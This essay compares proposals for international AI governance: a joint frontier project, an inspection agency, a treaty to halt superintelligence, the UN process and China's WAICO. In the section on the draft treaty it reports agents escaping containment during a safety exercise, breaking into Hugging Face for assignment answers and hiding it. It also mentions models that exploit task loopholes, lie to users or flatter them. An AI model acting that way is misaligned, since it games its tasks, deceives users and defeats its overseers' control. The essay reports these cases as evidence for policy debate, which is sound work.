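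The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work. Members would agree not to train any model above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project without its approval. The 100,000-chip data centre in the earlier example would reach that limit in about 116 days.

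Countries that stayed outside but kept to the limit would be "in good standing". They would receive a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all trade in AI-related products.

The United States would own 52 per cent of the project and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. Major ones, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five other founders.

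The United States could still reach two-thirds by itself if companies bought the whole 23 per cent. Companies' shares would carry no votes, so the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent. The only voting limit on Washington would then be the requirement that the other founders agree, which the draft treaty attached to the plan leaves out.

Forethought also proposes physical checks to stop the United States from seizing the data centres once AGI exists. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed, the project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require at least two-thirds of the founders. A government prepared to seize the data centres might also try to disable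 the switches beforehand, so the other founders would need staff on site who could notice.

The United States has three quarters of the known large-cluster compute and no obvious reason to accept any of this. Forethought argues that partners would share the cost, contribute talent and secure the supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or sell it to China. Forethought admits that such threats seem far-fetched today, and thinks they would become plausible only if governments believed that AGI was close and might leave them powerless.

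Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, proposes a similar coalition but puts security first. Members would begin by designing chips and data centres that could protect model weights against the most capable attackers. They would then test each other's models and agree on how much risk to accept before pooling their computing power and technical secrets to build AI well beyond human ability. Finally, they would distribute weaker versions of it around the world. Companies could build trust without taking a large risk in one step. One might commit 1 per cent of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3 per cent.

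### Would one project end the race?

The main argument for a single project is that it could pause without being overtaken. Companies with similarly capable models lose ground whenever they delay a release for more testing. Brundage argues that a project with a huge lead could move more slowly, and that small rivals would have little reason to cut corners if they couldn't catch up. The best safety and security engineers, who now work for competing companies, could also work on the same system. Forethought thinks that being able to pause, even for a few months at a time, could be hugely valuable during the fastest period of progress.

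But such a project can pause only as long as its lead lasts. The best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind closed ones. If private models are similarly close, a project without China that paused for six months could fall behind unless it had first widened its lead. That is why Forethought wants training runs 3 or 10 times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. It concedes that this would bring AGI sooner, but would gladly accept that for more control over the process. Brundage also expects progress to speed up once members pool their resources.

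This is a risky exchange, because the acceleration would come before the restraint. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Governments and companies that had invested such sums in return for a share of the profits would have strong reasons not to stop. A binding rule on when to pause, agreed before the money was spent, would greatly strengthen the case for the project.

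A single project would also concentrate power. Brundage warns that a badly designed one could make matters much worse, and wants to separate the place where the AI runs from the people who decide how to use it. Important decisions could require approval from a wide range of countries, and some could be made by randomly chosen citizens. Forethought expects a coalition of democracies to be safer than any one government, since each member would fear domination by the others. It still lists concentration of power among its main concerns, and only tentatively prefers an international project to well-regulated private companies.

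The effect of a single project on the risk of theft is harder to judge. It would have only one set of weights to defend, and national security agencies would help defend it. But it would also be the world's most valuable target for theft, and its staff would come from many countries. Brundage suggests dividing technical secrets among teams so that one leaker could not reveal everything, although this could make it harder for outsiders to trust the project. When he wrote, shortly before President Trump's second term, the protected areas on AI chips were too small for a full-sized model, and the largest data centres were not secure.

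### The case for inspection first

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that no realistic version of the idea would do much for safety. A new European laboratory would remain two or three generations behind unless development paused elsewhere. Merging the leading companies during a pause would help, but according to the essay there is no sign that their heads would agree to it. It identifies the main obstacle to safe AI as a lack of enforcement and political will. It therefore recommends that governments first agree on red lines, which are capabilities or uses of AI that they never allow, and then create an inspection agency to verify compliance.

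Supporters of joint research dispute that diagnosis. The Centre for Future Generations says the AI industry spends only about 2 per cent of its research budget on safety, while other industries spend 50 to 90 per cent. Inspectors can enforce a safety standard only if someone knows what makes a system safe, and Brundage points out that nobody has fully solved that problem. Frazier's *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* puts research on AI risks ahead of international rules.

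Governments could also combine a joint laboratory with an inspection agency. The Future of Life Institute (2024) proposed to concentrate frontier training in one international facility and have an inspection agency supervise the release of its models. Only countries that made a verifiable commitment to safe practices could import large amounts of compute. Forethought's project would also need inspectors to check that no member secretly exceeded 10²⁷ FLOP. A monopoly on frontier AI therefore depends on inspection, which can begin without a joint laboratory. This supports the essay's order of priorities for the single project, but not for a modest safety institute, which could open before either inspections or the single project began.

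### With and without China

Forethought proposes inviting China to join, but not as a founder, because it presumes that the United States would not accept that. To make membership more acceptable to Beijing, it would also leave Taiwan out of the founding group, despite Taiwan's role in chip production. Taiwan could join later under the name Chinese Taipei.

The terms would still give China very little control. Even if it bought the full 23 per cent on offer, the United States and the other founders would hold 67 per cent, just over the two-thirds needed for major decisions. China would have no kill switch, no part of the encrypted weights and no project data centre on its territory, because these go only to founders. In return for giving up independent frontier training, it would receive profits, a minority vote and the right to buy advanced chips, which American export controls now restrict.

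A serious offer to China would probably have to include enough votes to block major decisions, a share in the physical controls and a firm rule on military use. Brundage calls military use one of the hardest parts of the plan and has not settled on an answer. Washington would have to relax its chip controls and let Chinese engineers work close to the most valuable software in the world. Politics can also interrupt such cooperation, as when CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022 after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A country that left an AI project could keep what its engineers had learned.

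Leaving China out would make the project easier to set up but would turn a race among companies into a race between blocs. Brundage expects the coalition to have an advantage because it could draw on more talent, while China would have to rely on its own researchers and whatever it could steal. He also thinks China might become more competitive in computing power within several years. Forethought acknowledges that excluding China could lead to racing or conflict, and that some countries might threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres to stop the United States from building AGI alone. China could have the same reason to threaten a coalition that excluded it.

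Brundage thinks China could join later if the early security work was open and effective, because most aspects of the project would not need to be secret. Safety research would be an easier place to start. A joint institute could study open-weight models, the best of which is Chinese, without asking any company to hand over private weights. This would let Chinese and Western researchers work on the same models before their governments had agreed on who should control the most advanced ones. The institute would not stop the AI race, and some of its findings could help developers build more capable systems.

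## A treaty to halt the development of superintelligence

Supporters of a halt want governments to ban everyone, including governments, from building superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe. They think an agency that licensed such systems would offer no protection, because its inspectors would have no reliable test of safety and would eventually approve a disastrous system. A research group published a full draft treaty in November 2025, and politicians in the United States, Britain and Canada have since taken up the idea.

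President Trump gave the word "superintelligence" a broader sense on 22 September 2026, when he told the UN General Assembly that AI in general would be renamed "super intelligence" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

### Why supporters reject licensing

The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody, including "regulators or an international standards body", knows how to align advanced AI, meaning to make it reliably pursue what people want.

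Scher and colleagues start from the fact that training sets a model's weights automatically, and nobody can read the model's goals from those numbers or adjust those goals by hand. Developers also fail at problems easier than controlling a superintelligence. Users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and some models exploit loopholes in their tasks or lie to users. They say the hardest problems will probably appear only when an AI is so capable that people could not recover from a failure, so regulators might not get to learn from accidents as they usually do.

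The evidence of failures in current models is good and has grown since the paper appeared. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. They broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. The claim about superintelligence, however, is a prediction that experiments on weaker systems cannot settle.

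Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues say that many put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI could outperform people at every task, which means most thought the chance was lower. Scher and colleagues argue that even 10 per cent would be intolerable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

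In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, the former British defence secretary Des Browne compares developing superintelligence to the first nuclear test. Some scientists had feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extremely unlikely and went ahead. Browne points out that nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

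### What the draft agreement would forbid

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The agreement would therefore have to cover the whole world.

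It would limit new models by the size of the training run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers submit code and data beforehand, use only methods on an approved list, and need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
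| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is very low. It is a hundredth of the level at which Belfield's plan for an inspection agency would require developers to notify their governments, and a thousandth of the limit in Forethought's plan for a joint project. The 100,000-chip data centre in the earlier examples would reach it in less than three hours. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling, including China's DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict how much training would make a model dangerous, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same amount of compute.

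To make these limits enforceable, each country would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips and move it into a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners would keep their chips, but a small firm might have to house them in someone else's data centre and use them remotely. The threshold fits the training limits because a hidden cluster below it would be too slow for a forbidden run. By the paper's calculation, 16 H100s would need about a week to complete 10²² FLOP and two years to complete 10²⁴.

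The agreement would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make compliance impossible to verify. The restrictions would cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many sites, more efficient AI chips and new ways to manufacture them. A division of the coalition's technical body would sort such work into "controlled" research, which it would monitor, and "banned" research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal.

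### Who would run it, and when it would end

Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would set policy, appoint a director-general and approve inspections of suspicious sites. It would act only when all its members agreed, and could admit other powerful states later. The Coalition Technical Body would track chips, check how their owners used them and keep the list of approved training methods. In an emergency, the director-general could immediately change the FLOP limits, the cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

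Countries that didn't join the treaty would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. They could still rent computing power in member states, under monitoring. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or attack its data centres. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

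The halt has no end date, and Scher and colleagues expect that it might last for decades. They suggest four conditions for lifting it:

- Alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years.
- Experts agree on which methods would work for superintelligence.
- Strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- A globally monitored project is ready to develop the technology cautiously.

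World leaders could add other conditions, such as a plan for mass unemployment. None of the conditions has a measurable threshold, so the decision to end the halt would be political. Since the council needs unanimity, either Washington or Beijing could keep the halt in force after the other had decided it was safe to proceed. The two together could end it against the wishes of every other member.

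### The campaign of 2026

Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) asked the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then negotiate an international agreement based on "trust but verify". Members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone outside the agreement who tried to build it. He wanted governments to act quickly because the necessary hardware might become too small to monitor within a few years. He counted more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who had warned of extinction and called for binding limits, up to a ban. Three months later, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

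Browne advises Britain to proceed in the same order, first banning superintelligence on British soil and then forming a coalition of states to extend the ban worldwide. In September, more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked Andy Burnham to back a bill by Alex Sobel, an MP, to ban superintelligence. The government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

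Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill, the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had rules for approving it. The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements that prevent superintelligence everywhere. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, but Cappelletti gave it little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress.

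The American bill and the draft treaty define superintelligence differently. The treaty defines it as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The bill also covers any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. That might include models already on sale. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to count as AGI. Negotiators would have to choose between these definitions before they could say what a ban prohibited.

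The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks, made a different set of demands after that month's speeches at the UN. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the calls for coordination but wanted every country to do four things:

1. License AI companies only if they guarantee, before development and again before release, that their systems are safe and controllable.
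2. Hold companies liable for harm, and make executives criminally liable if it is significant.
3. Halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI that improves itself.
4. Shut companies that fail basic safety requirements out of the market.

Each country could begin without waiting for a treaty. The first demand looks like the licensing that Scher and colleagues reject, but it would work as a ban if they are right that no company can give such a guarantee.

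Some heads of AI companies have said they would slow down if others did too. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites such statements from early 2026 by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. A treaty is meant to satisfy that condition. But such promises are easy to make while nobody can verify that the others have stopped.

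### Better algorithms and the ban on research

A fixed FLOP limit gets weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, could in little more than four years produce a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. To keep up, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. Eventually, inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues do not want. A single discovery can also reduce the compute needed by as much as about two years of gradual improvement would. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold.

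Scher and colleagues reply that this is why the agreement must restrict research. The historical trend supports them on the need for a ban but does not show that a ban would work. They admit that a small group exploring a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers, and they warn that such an approach could make the compute limits useless.

Progress since 2025 has created another difficulty for the draft, which mainly prevents new training because it assumes that existing models are not dangerous to run. Once a finished model can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors would also have to control what people use it for, and Scher and colleagues say this would require more invasive measures. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter. If Brockman is right about Astra, a treaty signed now would need much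 stricter rules for running models than the draft contains.

A ban on research is also hard to define. The draft restricts methods that would "significantly increase" a general model's abilities, but researchers often can't tell in advance what a method will do, and an improvement made for medical AI may help general models too. Scher and colleagues hope the ban will do negligible harm outside AI. This seems optimistic for hardware, since some of the processes used to make AI chips are also used to make smartphone chips.

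Enforcement would be intrusive. Officials would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place American and Chinese auditors in some organisations. The paper argues that this is manageable because leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, perhaps a few hundred of them critical. But the main hardware companies employ around a million people. The paper cites as precedents American laws on nuclear secrets and the export rules that held back private cryptography until 1996. These laws show that a government can restrict research, but it remains unsettled in the United States whether the nuclear secrecy rules violate free speech.

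Scher and colleagues respond to the objection that these measures would help authoritarian governments by arguing that superintelligence would be worse, because it might leave the most powerful technology in the hands of one to ten people. Their argument is a reason to fear the race, but it doesn't make the surveillance safe. To limit abuse, they propose narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries.

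### Would a halt reward cheating?

A country that kept to the treaty could fall behind one that secretly broke it. The draft relies on detecting violations: American and Chinese intelligence agencies would watch each other, whistleblowers could claim asylum, and inspectors could enter a suspicious site within 24 hours. This plan is most convincing for large projects. The authors think intelligence agencies could find clusters of 10,000 chips, but are unsure about clusters of 1,000.

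The inspection rule has a serious weakness because every such inspection needs the Executive Council's unanimous approval. The United States or China could therefore veto a visit to its own data centre. A veto would look suspicious, but the other side could then only rely on its spies or leave the agreement.

Miotti and Browne argue that no country has an interest in building something that would destroy it too. That argument would persuade only governments that believe superintelligence would destroy them. A government that expected to control it would have an enormous amount to gain from building it, and the most to gain if its rivals had stopped. Sanders compares the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and Miotti notes that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation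 Treaty. The world survived those failures, whereas Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange.

The draft treaty lets countries keep their chips, so an open violation might be quicker than a secret one. If countries destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but everyone would lose the AI they use now. The paper is "optimistic" that strong verification would be enough if countries had the will to enforce the rules, which it acknowledges they do not yet have.

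Even if nobody cheated, the United States and China would give up different things. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would lose its technological lead. China would no longer have to fear being left behind, but it might find it harder to catch up in chip-making, because the agreement restricts research on better chips and requires the council's unanimous approval for transfers of manufacturing equipment.

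### The cost of waiting

A long halt would delay the benefits that more capable AI could bring to medicine, science and the economy. Scher and colleagues accept this drawback and try to limit it by exempting specialised systems and allowing continued access to existing models. That access could still be interrupted, because owners would have to switch off any group of chips whose activity inspectors could not verify. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring devices built into chips to take another two to five years to develop, so until then verification would rely heavily on inspectors working on site.

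A shorter halt would sacrifice less. Scher and colleagues agree that five years might reduce the danger substantially, but doubt that it would be enough, since nobody knows how hard alignment is. Some AI companies hope to speed up alignment research by having AI systems do it. Critics reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones too dangerous to trust. Neither side has much evidence for its forecast. People who think extinction is very unlikely have little reason to give up the benefits for decades, though someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent may accept that delay.

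Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign the full agreement soon, so they sketch a gradual path. The United States and China would begin by declaring that neither will be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential information each year about their most consequential systems, and give notice of large training runs. In the next stage, they would negotiate the ban on large training runs and test ways to verify compliance with it. Governments could take the early steps without believing that superintelligence would kill everyone, but those steps wouldn't oblige them to agree to a halt.

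## Bodies open to every state: the UN process and the Shanghai organisation

An inspection agency, a joint laboratory or a halt would probably give most of the control to countries that already have advanced AI or make the chips for it. Supporters of bodies open to every state want to include the other countries, which have little part in building the technology but will live with its effects. Two such efforts are under way. The United Nations set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025, and China has launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai.

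### The case for giving every country a seat

UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Shanghai conference where Xi Jinping announced WAICO in July 2026 that "every nation needs a seat at the table." According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he also warned against leaving AI to a handful of countries or companies. Companies in the United States and China already build almost all frontier AI. If only these two governments wrote the rules, billions of people would live under them without having had a say. 经济日报's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary from China's state-run Economic Daily, argues that AI governance is badly fragmented and that developing countries are seriously under-represented in it.

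The argument is about access to AI as much as votes. A government whose hospitals and schools hardly use AI can already see what it loses by being left out, while the worst disasters that researchers fear are still forecasts. If an international body only restricted AI, such a country would share the burden and might get nothing in return. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN panel concluded the divide between countries comes from unequal capacity to influence how AI develops. That capacity depends on infrastructure, trained people and competent public services, so cheap subscriptions to foreign models alone would not close the gap.

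Wide membership might also make safety rules more effective. A group of rich countries can't stop a developer from moving to a non-member with weaker rules. A country that had helped write the rules, and received training or computing power in return for following them, would have more reason to turn that developer away. Jianyun Huang also argues in Völkerrechtsblog that equal standing in an organisation's main assembly would help poorer states resist domination by the most technologically advanced ones.

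This is a good case for being heard, but governments would hold the seats, and some of them don't answer to the people AI affects. A seat also gives a country no power over a company in California or Beijing unless the company's home government agrees to enforce the rules.

Governments and other groups also want different things from such a body. The UN's consultations before the first Global Dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Governments put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, infrastructure and institutions, while most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly. The ranking suggests that a body with one vote per government would spend more time on training and access than on the risks of the next frontier model, though it doesn't show that governments think AI is safe.

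### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), or resolution 79/325, created both UN bodies. Member states adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025, having committed to creating the bodies in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on technology policy. A draft before the General Assembly in July 2025 limited both bodies to non-military AI.

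The panel's 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. They elect co-chairs from both developed and developing countries, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count*. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

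The panel presented its preliminary report in Geneva in July 2026. It covers seven fields, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. Among other harms, it documents links between severe mental health problems and chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. The panel also found that the software tasks AI agents can handle were doubling in size every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. At that pace, the tasks would grow three- to eightfold between annual reports. The panel plans shorter briefs in between on the environment, child safety and how well different governance instruments work.

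Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations, because they thought these would politicise the panel's evidence. This helps in a divided UN, since Washington and Beijing can accept a finding about hacking without accepting any proposed treaty. But governments can also welcome the findings and do nothing. Recommendations may be hard to avoid in the brief on governance instruments. If the panel found that voluntary commitments usually fail, readers would take that as advice to pass laws.

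Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors argue in a Tech Policy Press article, cited by Tanner and colleagues, that the preliminary report does not establish the panel's independence. The disclosure rule deals with experts' private interests but does less about pressure from governments, which Ho and colleagues expected any such panel to face.

The Global Dialogue was first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It was the first international AI forum where all 193 UN member states met with companies, academics and civil society. Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. Its four themes were the opportunities of AI, the divide between countries, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights and oversight. Guterres asked for guaranteed access for developing countries, a pledge on child safety, and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. The European Union wanted a credible,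 independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. The United States, which opposes global governance of AI, sent a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

Later that month, Tanner and colleagues recorded a private discussion in which more than one participant called the meeting the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the debate abstract and couldn't see what would come next. Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, argues that these UN initiatives cannot produce binding rules and notes that nobody there is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

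The Dialogue may also be short-lived. The panel has a three-year remit, but the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. That session will coincide with a review of the Global Digital Compact, which gives governments an occasion to extend the Dialogue. If they don't, the Shanghai organisation could be the only standing intergovernmental organisation devoted to AI and open to every state.

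### From a Chinese initiative to an organisation

Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi proposed in 2023. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, highlights two of the initiative's principles: countries should respect each other's sovereignty when they use AI, and they should develop it as a global public good under the UN. The public-good principle supports sharing models and skills, but the emphasis on sovereignty is hard to reconcile with foreign inspectors in a country's data centres.

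Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where China also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Xi took the proposal to the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that November. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes this as the first time China's top leader had formally presented the proposal to a multilateral summit. Xi wanted countries to cooperate on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. The United States skipped the leaders' part of the meeting.

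*China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment two months before the founding ceremony, argues that Beijing's AI diplomacy used to centre on infrastructure and the accompanying technical standards but now aims to remake the norms and institutions of AI governance. India's World quotes Basu as saying that Washington is "rapidly retreating" from international work on such norms and has withdrawn funding for cyber diplomacy. This explains the timing of the organisation's founding well. China could have pursued the same ideas through the UN alone, but an organisation that it designed and hosts gives it more control over the agenda.

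### What the agreement contains

The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO is therefore not a UN agency, although Guterres attended the signing. Magliveras has analysed the agreement's main articles.

Article 2 lists four purposes:

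- to develop human-centred AI that is available to all;
- to expand cooperation in an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment;
- to narrow the AI divide by making technology and services more accessible;
- to address risks together and promote safe, ethical and trustworthy AI.

China could cite the wording on non-discrimination against American export controls, although the agreement gives WAICO no means to lift them.

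Article 3 restricts WAICO to civilian AI and lists its functions. It will support training, encourage joint research and open-source development, and match countries that need AI products or expertise with countries that can supply them. It will also help members align their strategies, rules and technical standards, promote global governance in line with the UN process, and work with other international organisations. The civilian limit makes it easier for states to join but is hard to apply to frontier models, because the same model can write software for a hospital and look for flaws in a rival's military network.

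Articles 5 and 6 create a Council to make decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out. The Council elects its chair at an annual plenary session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", but the agreement does not define the chair's powers. The Council can set up subsidiary bodies. SESEC notes that the Council can also admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, so the United States could observe without joining. AI companies can give money but cannot be observers.

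Article 9 sets out how WAICO is funded. Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which sorts countries into ten classes and has an extra one for the least developed. The Council may also consider members' level of development and ability to pay. Other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals can contribute if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. WAICO can also earn revenue from joint projects. A Chinese AI company could pay for a training programme built around its own models, and the Council would have to judge whether the money distorted WAICO's purposes.

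Under Article 10, any state may apply to join, and the Council approves applications, with no stated criteria. A member can leave under Article 17 by giving at least a year's written notice, but must still pay what it owes.

### Who has joined, and whether WAICO exists yet

Twenty-nine countries signed on 16 July 2026, and eight more signed by the end of the month. SESEC's list of the 37 has 16 countries in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa are among the larger members. The list did not include India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia or any member of the G7 group of rich democracies. A Chinese exchange centre estimated that the 37 covered nearly half the world's territory and population.

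By November WAICO had 38 founding members. On 9 November Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, announced that China had been the first to ratify the agreement (曹 and 孙 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, Xinhua). He added that WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, and that China was working to make it fully operational.

Article 15 requires three ratifications before the agreement enters into force. After China's decision it still needed two more, so the 38 founders had a headquarters city and a signed text but no functioning Council. WAICO could start soon after two friendly governments ratify, but the Council would then begin work without most of the countries that signed.

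### How many votes carry a decision

Under Article 7, the Council must decide by consensus. If every effort to reach consensus fails, two-thirds of the members "present and voting" can adopt a decision, provided that at least two-thirds of all members attend. The table shows how this works with three members, with the original 29 and with all 38, assuming everyone who attends votes for or against.

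| Members | Minimum attendance | Votes needed at minimum attendance | Votes needed if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras gives lower figures, 13 votes for an organisation of 29 and one vote for an organisation of three. Those figures are right only if some members abstain, because under the usual rule an abstaining member does not count as voting. Thirteen votes out of 20 are 65 per cent, slightly less than two-thirds, but if one of the 20 abstains, 13 out of 19 is 68 per cent and the decision passes. With two of three members present, one vote is only half, so it is enough only if the other member abstains. If ten of the 20 abstained, seven votes would be enough to pass a decision in an organisation of 29.

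Magliveras is still right to worry about a very small Council. It would probably adopt the rules of procedure and the financial regulations, which have to set the chair's powers and the scale of contributions. In a Council of three, any two members could approve both. China will almost certainly be one of the three, but the other two could outvote it. Countries that ratified later would join under rules they had not written, and would need a consensus or a two-thirds majority to change them.

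### What WAICO could do about frontier AI

WAICO's stated task is to align rules and share good practice. Its purposes and functions do not include inspecting data centres, licensing models, limiting training runs or punishing members that ignore a standard. Magliveras thinks it might still produce binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty, and could then bring them into UN debates as an organisation in its own right. That would be a large step beyond coordination, and members would have to want it.

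WAICO's membership is a bigger obstacle. Among the founders, only China has companies close to the frontier. Even if every country except the United States joined WAICO and obeyed it, its rules would cover only a quarter of the known large-cluster compute. A binding limit on frontier training would in practice apply almost entirely to Chinese companies, and it is hard to see why Beijing would propose one while American companies remained free to continue.

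Huang's defence of WAICO, published in Völkerrechtsblog a week after the signing, proposed a much more ambitious organisation than the agreement created. It called for binding safety standards, compliance monitoring, a way to settle disputes and a fund for technology transfer. Members would share a pool of computing power and a facility for evaluating frontier models. A civil society council would give affected communities, developers and governments an equal voice. To avoid years of deadlock, states would agree on a general framework first and add obligations in later protocols. The signed agreement has the general framework, and the Council could create an evaluation facility as a subsidiary body, but members have no duty to submit models to it.

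Defenders can argue that WAICO may grow, as the IAEA did after starting with narrow powers. However, both nuclear superpowers belonged to the IAEA from the beginning, while WAICO starts without the country that has most of the computing power, so it would need new members as well as new rules. Magliveras expects that the European Union, which already has a binding AI law, will never be interested in joining.

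Most critics worry more about WAICO's usefulness to China than about its weakness. Cronin's *How US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap* (Hudson Institute) warns of a "tech trap" with worse consequences than the debts some countries took on under China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. In Cronin's account, WAICO would be the diplomatic part of a package that also includes Chinese models, training, standards and infrastructure. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) similarly describes an effort by China to win over the Global South and use its numbers to help set norms. *China’s AI Diplomacy and the Global South*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, links the spread of Chinese open-weight models to Beijing's ambition to lead future governance.

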